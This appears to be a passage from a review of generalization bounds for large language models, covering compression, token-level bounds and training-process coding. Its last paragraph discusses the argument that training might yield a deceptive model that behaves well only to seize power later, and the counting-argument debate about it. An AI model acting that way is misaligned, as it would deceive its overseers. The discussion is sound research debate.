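Compression is another way to bound the information needed to describe a network, because a short file that reproduces the network is a short description of it. The Occam bound then applies with a prior that gives shorter files more probability. A bound on a language model's loss is vacuous if guessing uniformly among all tokens would satisfy it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of about 10.8 nats per token.

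*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million weights. It compressed the difference between the initial and trained weights using low-rank matrices and a random subspace. But because it counted each document as a single example, it had few examples and needed extreme compression. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that these compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

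Lotfi's team counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the team used an inequality that compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Because there are far more tokens than documents, milder compression was enough to give informative bounds. Rounding the weights to between two and four bits worked for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. However, the guarantee covers only new next tokens after passages from the training text and does not directly apply to new passages.

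*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. For the paper's example, a model with one weight for every 20 training tokens, stored at three bits per weight, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token on top of a training loss of about 2. This guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, which is like choosing between about 45 equally likely tokens, while the training loss is like choosing between seven or eight. The guarantee is far better than guessing, but the gap in practice is much smaller, close to zero for models trained on each text about once.

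Storing a fixed number of bits per weight also ignores how much the network has learned. At the start of training, a random seed and the architecture fully describe the network. Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information training adds by summing how far the loss at each step exceeded the final loss. In the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so a model 100 times as large would contain about ten times as much information. The estimate does not provide a way to compress the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a closely related quantity to develop a guarantee on test error.

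The tightest of these bounds comes from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, who compress the training process:

1. A student model generates candidate batches of training text, using random numbers that anyone with the same seed can reproduce.
2. A teacher model, trained on real text, selects one candidate so that the selected batches follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The file records the number of the selected candidate, and the student trains on it.

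Anyone with the file and the seed can repeat the training without the teacher. Recording a selection takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions, so it takes almost none when the two agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the total came to about one bit per weight. By Finzi and colleagues' calculation, that would cut the allowed gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7.

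The bound improved as the models grew, and at the same loss larger models had shorter files. The bound was also better than that for a hypothetical method that rounds every weight to four bits with no loss of accuracy. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, because the file kept growing faster than the training loss fell. But the file describes the student, not the original model, and its length never falls, even if the student later forgets what it learned.

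These bounds show that trained language models are much simpler than their weight counts suggest. They help less with the original puzzle of why networks that fit their training data exactly still generalise. When a model reads each text only once, its training loss is measured on text it has not yet trained on, so a small gap between training and test loss is less surprising. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument does not explain why the complexity is low.

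Wilson, a co-author of the last three of these papers that give bounds for language models, argues more broadly in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model needs only a soft preference for simple solutions. For example, an engineer can penalise departures from a symmetry instead of building it into the architecture, so that the model can still learn exceptions if the data contain them. On this view, weight decay, flatness and the function prior need not compete, since each can supply a soft preference. The argument explains why having many weights is not a problem in itself, but one still has to show that the network's particular preference suits the data.

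### Where the explanations disagree

The small-norm and volume accounts can agree about a basin but differ on which network training returns. For a weight that doesn't affect the loss, the Gaussian with the shortest description has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Weight decay returns the centre of this Gaussian, whereas posterior sampling returns a random draw from it. Musat's theorem concerns the smallest possible norm, while Guess and Check and P(f) concern typical samples, so evidence for one account does not automatically support the other.

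The PAC-Bayes penalty for large weights also depends on where the prior is centred. The initial weights are random and independent of the data, so the prior can be centred on them instead of on zero, as Jin and colleagues do. The penalty then grows with the distance the weights have moved from their initial values, and weight decay can raise it by pulling them towards zero.

The amount of information needed to describe a network can't settle the dispute between architecture and optimiser, because the bounds hold however the network was found. A solution may need little information because the architecture makes such solutions common, or because the optimiser found a rare one. Because the bounds don't depend on the training method, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) can apply them to language models after reinforcement learning, describing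 only the change from the pretrained weights.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues favour the architecture as the explanation, citing earlier evidence that SGD finds functions about as often as random sampling does. Achille and colleagues give the optimiser a larger role, arguing that gradient noise drives it out of sharp minima. The escape formula they quote assumes equal noise in every direction, but SGD's noise is uneven, and they cite later work that extends the formula. Direct comparisons with Guess and Check suggest that both matter in many small image networks: the architecture makes memorising solutions rare, and the optimiser finds better-than-average solutions among the rest. Very wide matrix factorisations are an exception, because random solutions there do no better than chance while gradient descent succeeds.

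The choice of what to count also matters in a debate about deceptive AI. Some researchers argue that training could easily produce a model that behaves well only to gain power later, because many different goals would lead a model to do this. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that networks memorise their data, since the vast majority of functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Critics such as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger answered that one should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Counting this way favours simple functions and correctly predicts generalisation, but it does not settle whether a deceptive model would be simpler than an honest one, and neither do measurements of P(f) on seven-bit inputs and small image sets.
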